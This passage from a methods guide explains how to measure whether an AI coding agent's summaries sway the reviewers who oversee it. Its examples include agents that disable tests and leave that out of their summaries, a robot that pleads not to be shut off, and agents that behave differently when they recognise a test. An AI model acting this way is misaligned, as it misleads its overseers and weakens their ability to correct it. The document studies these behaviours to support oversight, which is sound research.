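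Published figures have this problem. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* reports that pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code took 3.5 times as long to merge (55.8 hours versus 16.0). This comparison excludes unmerged requests, and reviewers merged only 115 of the 406 mismatched ones. It also pools five agents. For three of them, mismatched requests merged faster, although those three account for only 14 of the merges.

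Corrections also differ in severity, from rejecting one output to shutting the system down. Numbering the levels 1 to 4 and averaging them would make one shutdown equal to four rejections. It is safer to compare the share of decisions at or above each level. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* also asks how severe a decision each case needed. If r is the mildest decision that would have prevented the harm, the effect among cases that needed level r is

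Pr(D(1) ≥ r) − Pr(D(0) ≥ r)

where D(1) and D(0) are again the decisions with and without the scores. If a new version of the coding agent keeps deleting tests, for example, rejecting one pull request is too mild, because the team needs to roll the agent back.

Finally, a study can record whether the overseer looks at all, which helps to explain why corrections rise or fall. "Looking" needs a careful definition. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in 71 tasks where the agent's code had a silent defect:

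| Step | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. They "looked" in 92% of tasks by the loosest definition. A better measure is whether they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, which they did in only 49% of tasks.

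Easier substitutes worked poorly in the same study. Participants were confident in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. Keyboard activity was also misleading, because participants spent more of their time not typing in the tasks where they succeeded. They took longer on those tasks too, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for the tasks they failed, but they may have spent some of the extra time fixing the problems they had found.

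Analysts shouldn't restrict the main comparison to reviewers who looked. The summary may affect who looks, in which case the remaining reviewers in the two groups would no longer be alike.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

Let p₁ be the probability of correction with the agent's outputs and p₀ the probability with the comparator. There are three common ways to compare them. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

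*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of GitHub pull requests, provides real numbers to practise on. Developers accepted 83.8% (p₁) of agents' pull requests and 91.0% (p₀) of humans'. The two sets contain different code, so the gap is not a causal effect, but it is calculated the same way as one would be.

| Scale | Formula | Counting rejections | Counting acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
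| Absolute difference | p₁ − p₀ | +7.2 points | −7.2 points |
| Ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 1.80 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 1.95 | 0.51 |

We could accurately report either that agents' requests are 80% more likely to fail or that they are 8% less likely to succeed, because the size of the risk ratio depends on which event we count. If we count the other event, the risk difference only changes sign, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal.

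A ratio also doesn't show how many cases are affected. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a stroke to 0.6 times its former level. The drug prevents 6 strokes per 1,000 low-risk patients and 80 per 1,000 higher-risk patients. An absolute difference, in turn, doesn't show how large a change is relative to the starting risk, as with the rare shutdowns discussed earlier.

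Odds ratios mislead when people read them as ratios of probabilities. The two are close for rare events but differ more for common ones. In the study of mismatched descriptions, acceptance fell from 80.0% to 28.3%, a drop of 51.7 percentage points. The probability of acceptance fell by 65% and the odds by 90%. The paper reports the change as "51.7% lower", which readers could easily mistake for the relative drop in probability.

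The odds ratio for a whole population can also differ from the odds ratio shared by all its subgroups, even without confounding. Suppose a summary cuts rejections from 50% to 20% for routine requests and from 80% to 50% for risky ones. The odds ratio is 0.25 in each group. If half the requests are of each kind, the overall rate falls from 65% to 35%, and the odds ratio is 0.29. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, show that differences and ratios of rates for a whole population are always weighted averages of those for its subgroups, but that no general weights exist for odds ratios. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios, so adding a variable such as risk to the regression can change the result even in a perfectly randomised experiment.

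The absolute difference is therefore the best headline figure, provided the study also reports both rates so that readers can calculate other comparisons. A ratio is a useful addition when corrections are rare. It may also carry over better to other projects if the summary works by dissuading people from rejecting. If one in three people who would have rejected the work decide not to because of the summary, the rejection rate falls by a third, whether it started at 6% or 60%.

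### Splitting the cases by whether correction was warranted

On any of these scales, opposite effects on warranted and unwarranted corrections can cancel out. Suppose the agent completes 1,000 runs, 100 flawed and 900 sound, and only the flawed ones warrant correction.

| | Flawed runs (100) | Sound runs (900) | All runs (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected with a neutral report | 60 | 90 | 150 |
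| Corrected with the agent's summary | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Influence on correction | −20 points | +2.2 points | 0 |

Reviewers correct 150 runs whether they read the neutral report or the agent's summary, so the summary's average influence is zero. But the summary lowers the share of flawed runs they correct from 60% to 40% and raises the share of sound runs they correct from 10% to 12.2%. These changes cancel out because there are nine times as many sound runs as flawed ones (0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 2.2 ≈ 0). Reviewers make 130 mistakes with the neutral report (40 flawed runs missed and 90 sound runs corrected) and 170 with the agent's summary.

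The split also shows that reviewers have become worse at telling flawed runs from sound ones. If the summary had only made them more lenient, they would have corrected fewer runs of both kinds. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that oversight can fail either when people overlook a system's errors or when they override accurate outputs.

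Even the fall of 20 points is a net figure. The summary may have prevented exactly 20 warranted corrections, or prevented 30 and prompted 10 others. The totals are compatible with any number of prevented corrections from 20 to 60.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* proves that randomisation gets round part of the selective labels problem (rejected code never runs), which seems to rule out such a table outside a laboratory. Suppose the company randomly assigns 1,000 runs to each kind of report and later finds 40 flawed runs among those merged after reviewers saw the neutral report, and 60 among those merged after they saw the agent's summary. Because the assignment was random, both groups began with about the same number of flawed runs, so reviewers who saw the agent's summary must have caught about 20 fewer. The company learns this without examining any rejected runs, but it can't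 express the fall as a percentage of flawed runs without knowing how many there were. The method assumes that flaws in merged runs are eventually discovered, and that the report affects what happens only through the reviewer's decision.

The same paper applies the method to bail decisions. Seeing the algorithm's recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but the judge's error rate did not detectably change.

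### Who decides what was warranted

A flaw in a run doesn't always warrant a correction. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that a good decision depends on what would happen under each choice, and they sort cases by those outcomes. Their examples concern bail, but the categories also fit a coding agent.

| | No harm if corrected | Harm if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm if left alone** | Safe: the code is sound | Backlash: stopping a database conversion halfway corrupts the data |
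| **Harm if left alone** | Preventable: rejecting the code keeps a bug out | Hopeless: the same bug is already in the live software |

Correction is clearly warranted in preventable cases and clearly unwarranted in backlash cases. In other cases, it depends on the downsides of correction, such as the developers' time it takes. The people who answer for the damage should decide how many needless rejections are worth accepting to stop one serious bug, because data cannot settle that question. At the software company, this means management, perhaps with its customers or a regulator.

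Independent engineers, not the study's reviewers, should judge each run against management's standard, without seeing the agent's summary, the reviewer's decision or which report the reviewer read. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people's idea of a correct result often shifted while the agent worked, and one participant noticed an error but decided that it was acceptable. If a summary persuades reviewers that a flaw doesn't matter, and their opinion sets the standard, the run will count as sound and the study will miss the summary's influence. An AI judge could do some of the judging, but only after the company has checked it against human verdicts on a sample of runs.

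Researchers can also know the truth by planting the flaws themselves. The result then depends on which flaws they choose. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A study should therefore plant flaws of varied difficulty and report them separately.

The standard must also state whether it counts only what reviewers could have known at the time, as vigilance does, or also what came to light later.

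The company should write all this down before it sees any results, because when a flaw has several plausible definitions, someone can usually find one that gives the answer they want. It can test the wording on old runs from outside the study and add rulings on borderline cases. Careless labelling distorts the estimate even when the errors are unbiased. If 30 of the 100 runs labelled as flawed are really sound, the measured influence on "warranted" corrections shrinks from −20 points to about −13, assuming that the mislabelled runs are otherwise typical.

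Experts will still disagree about some runs. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the code fails on an empty file, someone can run the code. If they disagree about whether the failure matters, forcing a consensus would hide a real difference in values, so it is better to ask each expert for a yes or no and keep the split verdicts. A "partly" option tends to attract most of the answers. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich offered one in an early round of coding, it received 77% of the judgements.

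The study can then report the result under both a strict standard and a broad one. Suppose two experts agree that 80 of the 1,000 runs are flawed and disagree about another 60.

| Standard | Runs that warrant correction | Corrected, neutral report | Corrected, agent's summary | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts say flawed | 80 | 52 | 32 | −25 points |
| At least one says flawed | 140 | 68 | 50 | −13 points |

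The summary reduces warranted corrections under both standards, so the disagreement affects the size of the estimate but not its direction. If the direction had changed, researchers would have to report that the answer depends on whose standard one accepts.

### What to write down before collecting data

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees a system, what authority they have and how they monitor and intervene. It is a good starting point, partly because filling it in prompts researchers to check that the overseers can really act. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that doesn't work, and pressing such a button is not a correction. The study then needs a specification of about a page, including an equivalence margin, which is the largest influence that everyone agrees in advance is too small to matter. For the coding agent, the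 specification might read as follows.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | First review of each pull request the agent submits in March |
| Overseers | Developers with the right to merge or reject |
| What varies | The summary only; the code and test results stay the same |
| Comparator | A report by an engineer who has read the code and log, of similar length, including any disabled tests |
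| Main outcome | Rejection within seven days for a reason concerning the code |
| Other outcomes | Time to decision, with undecided requests counted as seven days; severity; whether the reviewer ran a check that could reveal the flaw |
| Scale | Difference in percentage points, with both rates printed |
| Warranted correction | Rejecting would prevent a failure on management's written list, judged on everything known after 60 days |
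| Who applies the standard | Two outside engineers who see neither the summary nor the decision |
| Disputed cases | Results under both the strict and the broad standard |
| Main estimate | Influence on warranted corrections, followed by influence on unwarranted ones |
| Equivalence margin | 5 percentage points for warranted corrections |

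## Running a randomised experiment with overseers

After writing its specification, the company recruits reviewers whose decisions count, arranges for some of the agent's pull requests to contain known flaws, and randomly assigns which report each reviewer reads. It then records what the reviewers do and when, and debriefs them at the end. Small choices at each step can change the experiment's result.

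### From recruitment to debriefing

The overseers should be people who make this decision in their ordinary work, and their decisions should take effect. People check less when nothing depends on the outcome. One of the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Skill also matters, so a company whose senior engineers review the agent's work will learn little from an experiment on interns. Beginners in the same study fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

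Reviewers should agree in advance to a study in which reports vary and some requests contain deliberate flaws, without being told which ones. This warning may make them more careful than usual. Both groups receive it, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them, but it may make the AI system's influence smaller than it would be among reviewers who weren't warned.

The next step is to choose which flaws to plant. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant two rounds of three tasks, with one correct solution, one silent defect and one visible failure in each round. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal the mistake, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this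 defect more often than any other. The pilot had not shown how widely success would vary between tasks, so planted flaws are worth testing on more than a handful of people.

How a flaw gets into the code also affects what the experiment measures. The simplest method is to edit the code after the agent has finished. The agent's summary then describes the code before the edit, so the experiment measures how reviewers respond to a sincere but mistaken report. If researchers want to measure how reviewers respond to what the agent chooses to disclose, the agent has to know about the flaw when it writes the summary. Researchers can give it tasks that tempt it to take shortcuts, such as a test it can't make pass, and keep whatever it writes. They can also show new reviewers old pull requests whose flaws were discovered later. Those summaries are genuine, but the sample leaves out flaws that nobody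 found.

No planted flaw should reach customers. An engineer outside the review team can keep a list of the flawed requests and block them after the reviewer has decided. The reviewer still believes that clicking "merge" merges the code, which is what matters for the measurement.

The experiment should also include plenty of sound requests, to measure unwarranted corrections and to avoid making reviewers suspicious. Two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* had a defect. One participant, after learning that they had failed a task they thought they had passed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Keeping flaws about as common as they are in ordinary work avoids this suspicion, but the study then needs more decisions.

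The software should choose the report at random only after the agent has submitted its work, so that the code and the summary are finished before anyone knows which group the request will join. Nobody who could steer requests into one group should be able to predict the choice. The Wisconsin trial of risk scores for judges assigned cases by whether the case number was odd or even, and only one clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not time their cases to include or exclude the score. Reviewers who never open their assigned report still count as members of that group.

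*Looks Fine to Me* varied the code and the order of the tasks, but gave no participant a substitute for the agent's own account. The study therefore shows how well people oversee an agent, but not how much the agent's account influences them.

While the experiment runs, the software records each decision, along with when the reviewer opened the report and when they decided. It should also record failed attempts to correct the agent, because a developer who presses "stop" has decided to correct it even if it carries on.

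Debriefing should wait until a reviewer has made their last decision, because feedback can change how they review. Researchers can then ask why the reviewer decided as they did and what they think the study was about, before revealing the flaws. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second. Participants were about as likely as before to do extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of it. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

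### A robot that asked to stay on

The most direct test of whether a machine can talk people out of switching it off used a humanoid robot, Nao. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, told participants that they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each person spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies from a script. Participants had learned of the on/off button only in passing, as one of the robot's functions.

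The experiment varied two things independently, giving four combinations (a 2×2 design). The robot was sociable with half of the participants, telling jokes and stories about itself, and polite but machine-like with the rest. At the end, a voice over the loudspeaker told everyone, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." The robot then begged half of each group not to switch it off and said it was afraid of the dark. It stayed silent with the others.

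Of the 89 people who took part, technical problems ruled out four. Among the remaining 85, 13 of the 43 who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not. Counting attempts to switch it off as corrections, the rates are 30/43 = 69.8% with the objection and 41/42 = 97.6% without it:

influence on correction = 69.8% − 97.6% = −27.9 percentage points (from the unrounded rates)

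The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 13 points to a fall of about 43. An interval calculated this way would contain the true effect in about 95% of such experiments. The objection almost certainly had an effect, but its size is uncertain. People who heard the objection were 12.7 times as likely to leave the robot on, but that ratio depends on the one person in the silent condition who did so. If one more person there had left it on, the ratio would have halved to 6.3, while the difference would have shrunk only from 27.9 to 25.5 points.

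The robot's sociability had no detectable effect on whether people switched it off. It did affect how long they hesitated, but not in the way Horstmann and colleagues had predicted.

| Average hesitation before trying to switch off | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable robot | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Machine-like robot | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Both | 10.0 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

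Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people hesitated longest with the machine-like robot because a sudden emotional outburst clashed with the impression they had formed of it. The averages leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off, and nearly all of those people had heard the objection. The experimenter came back after a couple of minutes, so if we count each person who left the robot on as having waited two minutes, the averages become roughly 43 seconds with the objection and 7 without it. Some people in the machine-like group also waited far longer than others (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds), so the average of 14.4 seconds isn't typical of that group.

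Counting attempts was important because the button was fiddly. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, only 36 succeeded on the first attempt, and eight needed between four and seven. If the experimenters had timed completed shutdowns instead, they would have mistaken trouble with the button for reluctance to switch the robot off.

When asked why they had left the robot on, eight of the 14 said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or were afraid of doing something wrong. Three said the choice had been theirs.

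This last answer points to the experiment's main weakness as evidence about oversight. Participants were given an option over the loudspeaker, and they disagreed about whether it was a request or a free choice. On a scale from 1 ("request") to 5 ("free choice"), their average rating was 2.9. Nobody had a duty to switch the robot off, and leaving it on did no harm. People behave differently when they are instructed to do something. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot replaced the student in Stanley Milgram's obedience study, and every participant followed orders to give it the highest electric shock. In another, every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. A manager with a written rule for when to shut an agent down might therefore be much harder to dissuade than a student with nothing at stake.

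The participants were also unusual in that nearly all were students, with an average age of 23, and most were on technical courses. The objection made people with a high affinity for technology hesitate longer, but it made no clear difference to those with strongly negative attitudes towards robots. The effect might have been smaller with sceptical overseers.

The control group heard nothing from the robot, so the measured effect of the plea includes the effect of the robot speaking at all. A third group could have heard a neutral sentence of the same length, such as a battery reading. The robot had also done nothing wrong, so the result shows that the plea influenced correction in general, but not whether it would have protected a robot that ought to be stopped.

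Later work on robots is consistent with this finding but does not replicate the experiment. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to turn off a robotic arm that raised no objection. Its motors either cut out at once or folded the arm slowly inwards, as if it were falling asleep. After the sudden stop, most participants described the arm as having died. Everyone had been told to turn it off, so the study measured how people interpreted the shutdown, not whether they would carry it out. Oberlender and Erel also cite a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to grant a robot's request to stay on.

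Language models raise the question again because they can tailor their objections. The robot in the 2018 experiment made the same plea to all 43 people who heard it object, whereas a coding agent could ask a developer why they want to stop it and respond to that reason. To repeat the experiment, researchers would put developers in charge of a coding agent that is visibly damaging a project, tell them that they are responsible for the project, and compare the effects of the agent's own reply to a stop request and a neutral status message. They should also include agents that are working properly, because talking a developer out of an unnecessary shutdown can be useful.

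### Judges with and without a risk score

Randomised trials in American courts involve judges with real authority, which the robot experiment lacked. The Public Safety Assessment uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation. These trials measure how much an algorithm's output changes the decisions of professionals who are responsible for the result. They don't measure influence on correction, because the judges aren't correcting the algorithm.

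The preliminary data from Dane County, Wisconsin, cover 1,891 first arrests. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. But the clerks calculated a recommendation in every case, even when the judge didn't see it, so the cases can be split by recommendation. The counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* give the following rates of cash bail.

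| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Release without cash bail | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

The score seems to have made the judge stricter where it recommended bail and more lenient where it did not. These two effects almost cancelled out, so someone who looked only at the average effect would have concluded that the judge ignored the score. Each effect is fairly uncertain alone, but together they make up the 5.6-point rise in agreement with the algorithm, which has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

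*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this pattern in the full results, finding modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% of cases to 45% when the score was available. Yet the share of people who committed a new crime barely differed (28% with the score and 27% without), and neither missed court dates nor days in jail changed detectably. Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the score may have been poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that bail itself may have made little difference, since they estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. An output can therefore influence decisions without improving or worsening their consequences.

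Lawyers on both sides saw the score when the judge did, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments. Similarly, a coding agent's summary might reach a reviewer through a colleague who has read it.

Imai and colleagues report a later trial of the same instrument in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. Utah's judges were generally harsher than the algorithm, whereas in Wisconsin the algorithm tended to be harsher than the judge. In both places, decisions moved towards the recommendation, so whether the score made decisions harsher or more lenient on average depended on how harsh the judges already were compared with the algorithm.

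A review of this literature, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. This may not hold for overseers of AI agents. The judges received a few numbers alongside a police officer's account of the arrest and, in Wisconsin, the lawyers' arguments. A reviewer who is short of time may have little to rely on except the agent's summary, and the agent can write a different one for every request.

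### Randomising cases or randomising overseers

The robot experiment randomised people, each of whom made one decision, while the Wisconsin trial randomised cases, so that one judge made some decisions with the score and some without it. Randomising cases gives far more data per overseer. It also compares each overseer with themselves, so differences in strictness between overseers don't distort the result. Its weakness is that overseers remember earlier cases, which can influence their later decisions.

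*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) shows how a person's earlier cases can affect their later decisions and make the estimate wrong. Standard analyses assume that each decision depends only on whether the person saw the algorithm's output in that case. Raji and Liu argue that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the output in only half of the cases may settle into a routine that makes little use of it, while a judge who always sees it may come to rely on it.

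They represent this with a quantity called responsiveness, the probability that a person follows the algorithm when the two disagree. In the simplest version, it rises with the share of past cases in which the person saw the output:

responsiveness = b + a × (share of past cases with the output)

Here b is the person's baseline responsiveness and a is how strongly exposure increases it.

Suppose reviewers with a neutral report reject 20% of the coding agent's requests, and the agent's summary always recommends merging. A reviewer who followed every summary would reject nothing, so the largest possible influence is −20 percentage points. With b = 0.1 and a = 0.4, the two designs give different results.

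| What the company randomises | Share of cases with the summary | Responsiveness | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, half with the summary | 0.5 for every reviewer | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 | −6 points |
| Reviewers, half of whom always get the summary | 1 for those reviewers | 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.5 | −10 points |

The effect of having every reviewer read the agent's summaries every day is −10, and randomising requests misses two-fifths of it. Raji and Liu prove that, in general, the gap is a × ρ / 2, where ρ is the average difference between the algorithm's recommendation and what the person would have decided alone.

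Randomising requests can also overstate the effect. If reviewers have time to follow up only a few of the warnings in an agent's reports, they respond less to each one as the number of warnings grows. Reviewers who see half as many warnings during the experiment will therefore take each one more seriously. Raji and Liu also model people who lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes.

In a simulation based on the Wisconsin data, they replaced the real judge with two or three imaginary ones who followed these rules. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how large the problem could be if people behave this way, but it contains no new observations of judges, so it isn't evidence that they do.

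The Wisconsin researchers looked for such spillovers between cases and reported no evidence of them. Raji and Liu reply that the check could not have detected this kind, because it tested whether the order in which the judge saw scored and unscored cases made a difference. After a few dozen cases, a judge who sees the score half the time has an average exposure close to one half in almost any order. The routine has formed by then, and shuffling the cases doesn't change it. Detecting this kind of spillover would require comparing people with different levels of exposure.

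*Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that one case affects the next. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. This suggests that an obvious failure makes people alert and that a single success is enough to relax them. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, because only six people contributed to the 1-in-11 result. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%).

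For the coding agent, neutral reports may be the stronger source of carry-over. A reviewer who learns from a neutral report that the agent has disabled a test will distrust the agent's summaries for the rest of the week. Under case-level randomisation, that distrust affects how the reviewer handles requests in the comparison group, which makes the two groups more alike.

The company has several designs to choose from.

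| Unit of randomisation | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | How does one summary affect a reviewer who is used to a mixture of reports? | Carry-over between requests |
| Each reviewer | What happens if a reviewer always gets the agent's summaries? | Few units, and reviewers differ greatly in skill |
| Each team | The same, when colleagues discuss what they have read | Even fewer units |
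| Each reviewer's share of summaries (none, half or all) | How much does carry-over change the answer? | Needs the most reviewers |

The last design follows a method economists use to study job-search programmes, where helping some people may harm others competing for the same jobs. With 60 reviewers, the company could give 20 of them only the agent's summaries, 20 only neutral reports, and 20 a random mixture. If the example's figures were right, the first two groups would differ by 10 points, while requests with summaries and requests with neutral reports in the third group would differ by 6, so the carry-over would be 4 points. Measuring the carry-over precisely would take a lot of data, since 20 reviewers who each make 50 decisions provide much less information than 1,000 separate people.

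If there are too few reviewers for that, the company can randomise requests and look separately at each reviewer's first request, before anything has carried over. If the influence on first requests is clearly different from the influence on later ones, the overall average is misleading. The test is weak in a small team because each reviewer has only one first request.

Randomising by something other than the overseer may not stop overseers' habits from carrying over between groups. The Utah trial randomised defendants and kept anyone arrested again in the same group, so that a score from one arrest couldn't affect the comparison at that person's next arrest. But the same judges still saw some defendants with scores and others without, so their habits could carry over just as in Wisconsin.

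When a company is deciding whether to give all reviewers the agent's summaries, randomising reviewers (or teams, if reviewers talk to each other) is better than randomising requests, as long as there are enough reviewers or teams. Randomising requests is reasonable for comparing two similar-looking versions of a summary, because reading one is unlikely to change how a reviewer treats the other.

### When the agent recognises the test

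An agent that can tell it is in an experiment may write more candid summaries than usual, and randomisation doesn't prevent this. If the software chooses which report to show after the agent has finished, the code is the same in both groups and the comparison is fair. The estimate is then correct for the summaries the reviewers read, but those may differ from the ones they usually get.

Suppose a summary that omits a disabled test lowers the rejection rate by 12 points, and a summary that mentions it has no effect. If the agent omits the disabled test in 5% of cases during the study, the average influence is 0.05 × (−12) = −0.6 points. If it does so in 30% of cases in ordinary work, the true figure is −3.6 points, so the experiment misses five-sixths of the influence even though it measured reviewers' reactions correctly.

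The best way to prevent the agent from tailoring its summaries to the study is to use summaries it wrote before anyone planned the study, although it may have mistaken some of its ordinary work for a test. For new work, the requests should come from real projects, and the planted tasks should be as untidy as real ones. A coding agent can often search the company's files and messages, so the company must keep the list of planted flaws and the study plan where the agent can't access them. The company should also keep the results out of the agent's training data, because training on them would teach the agent which summaries get flawed work approved.

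Researchers can then check whether the agent behaved normally during the study. They compare a sample of its summaries from the study with a sample from ordinary work, counting how often the summaries leave out a disabled test or make a claim that contradicts the raw log. In the example, they would find a rate of 5% in the study and 30% in ordinary work. They could then recalculate the average influence using the ordinary rate, provided that reviewers react to an omission in the same way in both settings. Matching rates would suggest that the agent behaved normally on the features they compared, but it may have changed something they didn't think to count.

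Reviewers can also recognise a test. Horstmann and colleagues note that their participants probably knew someone was observing them, even with the experimenter out of the room. People who feel watched may check more carefully. This is less likely in an experiment that runs quietly for months within ordinary work than in an afternoon laboratory session.

If an agent has reason to look good in a test and its summaries still lead reviewers to merge flawed code, the problem is probably at least as bad outside the test. The exception is when the scenario is so artificial that it provokes behaviour ordinary work would not, so researchers should look for the same kind of summary in real records. If the study finds no influence, researchers can safely conclude only that the summaries the agent wrote on those occasions did not change what those reviewers did by more than the interval allows.

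Researchers can also tell the agent to get its work approved and measure how much it influences reviewers' decisions. Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation similarly distinguish a model's success at influencing people from how often it tries. If the agent has little effect on reviewers even when it tries its hardest, it matters less whether it was holding back in the main study. But it could hold back here too, so a large effect is much stronger evidence that the agent can influence reviewers than a small effect is that it can't.

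## Comparing exposed overseers with held-out overseers

Reviewers who read both the agent's summaries and neutral reports carry what they learn from one request to the next. A company can avoid this by keeping some reviewers away from the summaries for the whole study. These held-out overseers judge the same requests as their exposed colleagues, and the difference between the two groups' decisions is an estimate of the agent's influence.

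### Two kinds of held-out overseer

Overseers can be held out in two senses. Some have not seen the outputs in question, and comparing them with exposed overseers shows whether those outputs changed the decision in this case. Others may read anything the system writes but never gave feedback used to train it. Comparing them with those who did shows whether the system has learned to suit particular judges.

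OpenAI made an early comparison of the training kind with InstructGPT, a language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the first model trains to score well with it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. Reward models were only slightly specific to the labelers they trained on, predicting 72.4% of those labelers' choices and 69.6% of the choices of labelers left out of the data.

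A small gap of this kind doesn't rule out influence, because a system may have learned to exploit a weakness that nearly everyone shares. Suppose the company trained its coding agent on the merge decisions of one team. In each team, the company now attaches a neutral report to half the requests and the agent's summary to the other half.

| Flawed requests rejected | Neutral report | Agent's summary | Influence |
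|---|---|---|---|
| Team whose decisions trained the agent | 55% | 30% | −25 points |
| Another team | 55% | 37% | −18 points |

If both teams had read only summaries, the company would have seen a 7-point gap between them and missed the 18 points of influence on everyone. The 7-point gap measures how far the agent has adapted to its own judges, provided the two teams would otherwise have reacted to summaries the same way.

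### Running the comparison

To measure the agent's influence, the company randomly divides its reviewers into two groups and sends each pull request to one randomly chosen reviewer from each group. Exposed reviewers get the code and the agent's summary. Held-out reviewers get the code and independent evidence, such as the original task description, tests that the company runs itself and the raw log of the agent's actions. Neither reviewer sees the other's decision. Only one decision can take effect, so the software picks one at random after both reviewers have decided, which gives both a reason to take the request seriously. The estimated influence is the exposed group's correction rate minus the held-out group's.

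Both groups judge the same requests, so neither can get harder ones by chance. The drawback is that every request must be reviewed twice.

Withholding the agent's summaries from some reviewers for six months, rather than once, can also reveal changes in reviewers' habits. Suppose that after six months the company gives everyone neutral reports for a week. Reviewers who had been reading the agent's summaries reject 14% of requests, and held-out reviewers reject 20%. Both groups are reading the same reports, so the 6-point gap must come from the earlier exposure. The company has to assign the groups before the six months begin. Comparing long-serving reviewers with new hires instead would confuse exposure to the agent with knowledge of the company's code.

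### What held-out overseers don't know

The main flaw in this design is that held-out overseers also miss true information from the system. For example, a coding agent might add a line that looks pointless but avoids a known bug in another program. Exposed reviewers read the agent's explanation and merge the code, while held-out reviewers reject it. A company looking for a problem with its oversight could wrongly attribute this difference to persuasion.

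As in the code-only comparison, adding a third group that reads a neutral report of the same facts partly fixes this problem. In the invented results below, all three groups have the independent evidence and judge the same 1,000 requests, 200 of which have flaws.

| What reviewers read besides the evidence | Flawed requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | All requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
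| Nothing | 110 of 200 (55%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 27.0% |
| A neutral report | 120 of 200 (60%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 18.4% |
| The agent's summary | 80 of 200 (40%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 12.8% |

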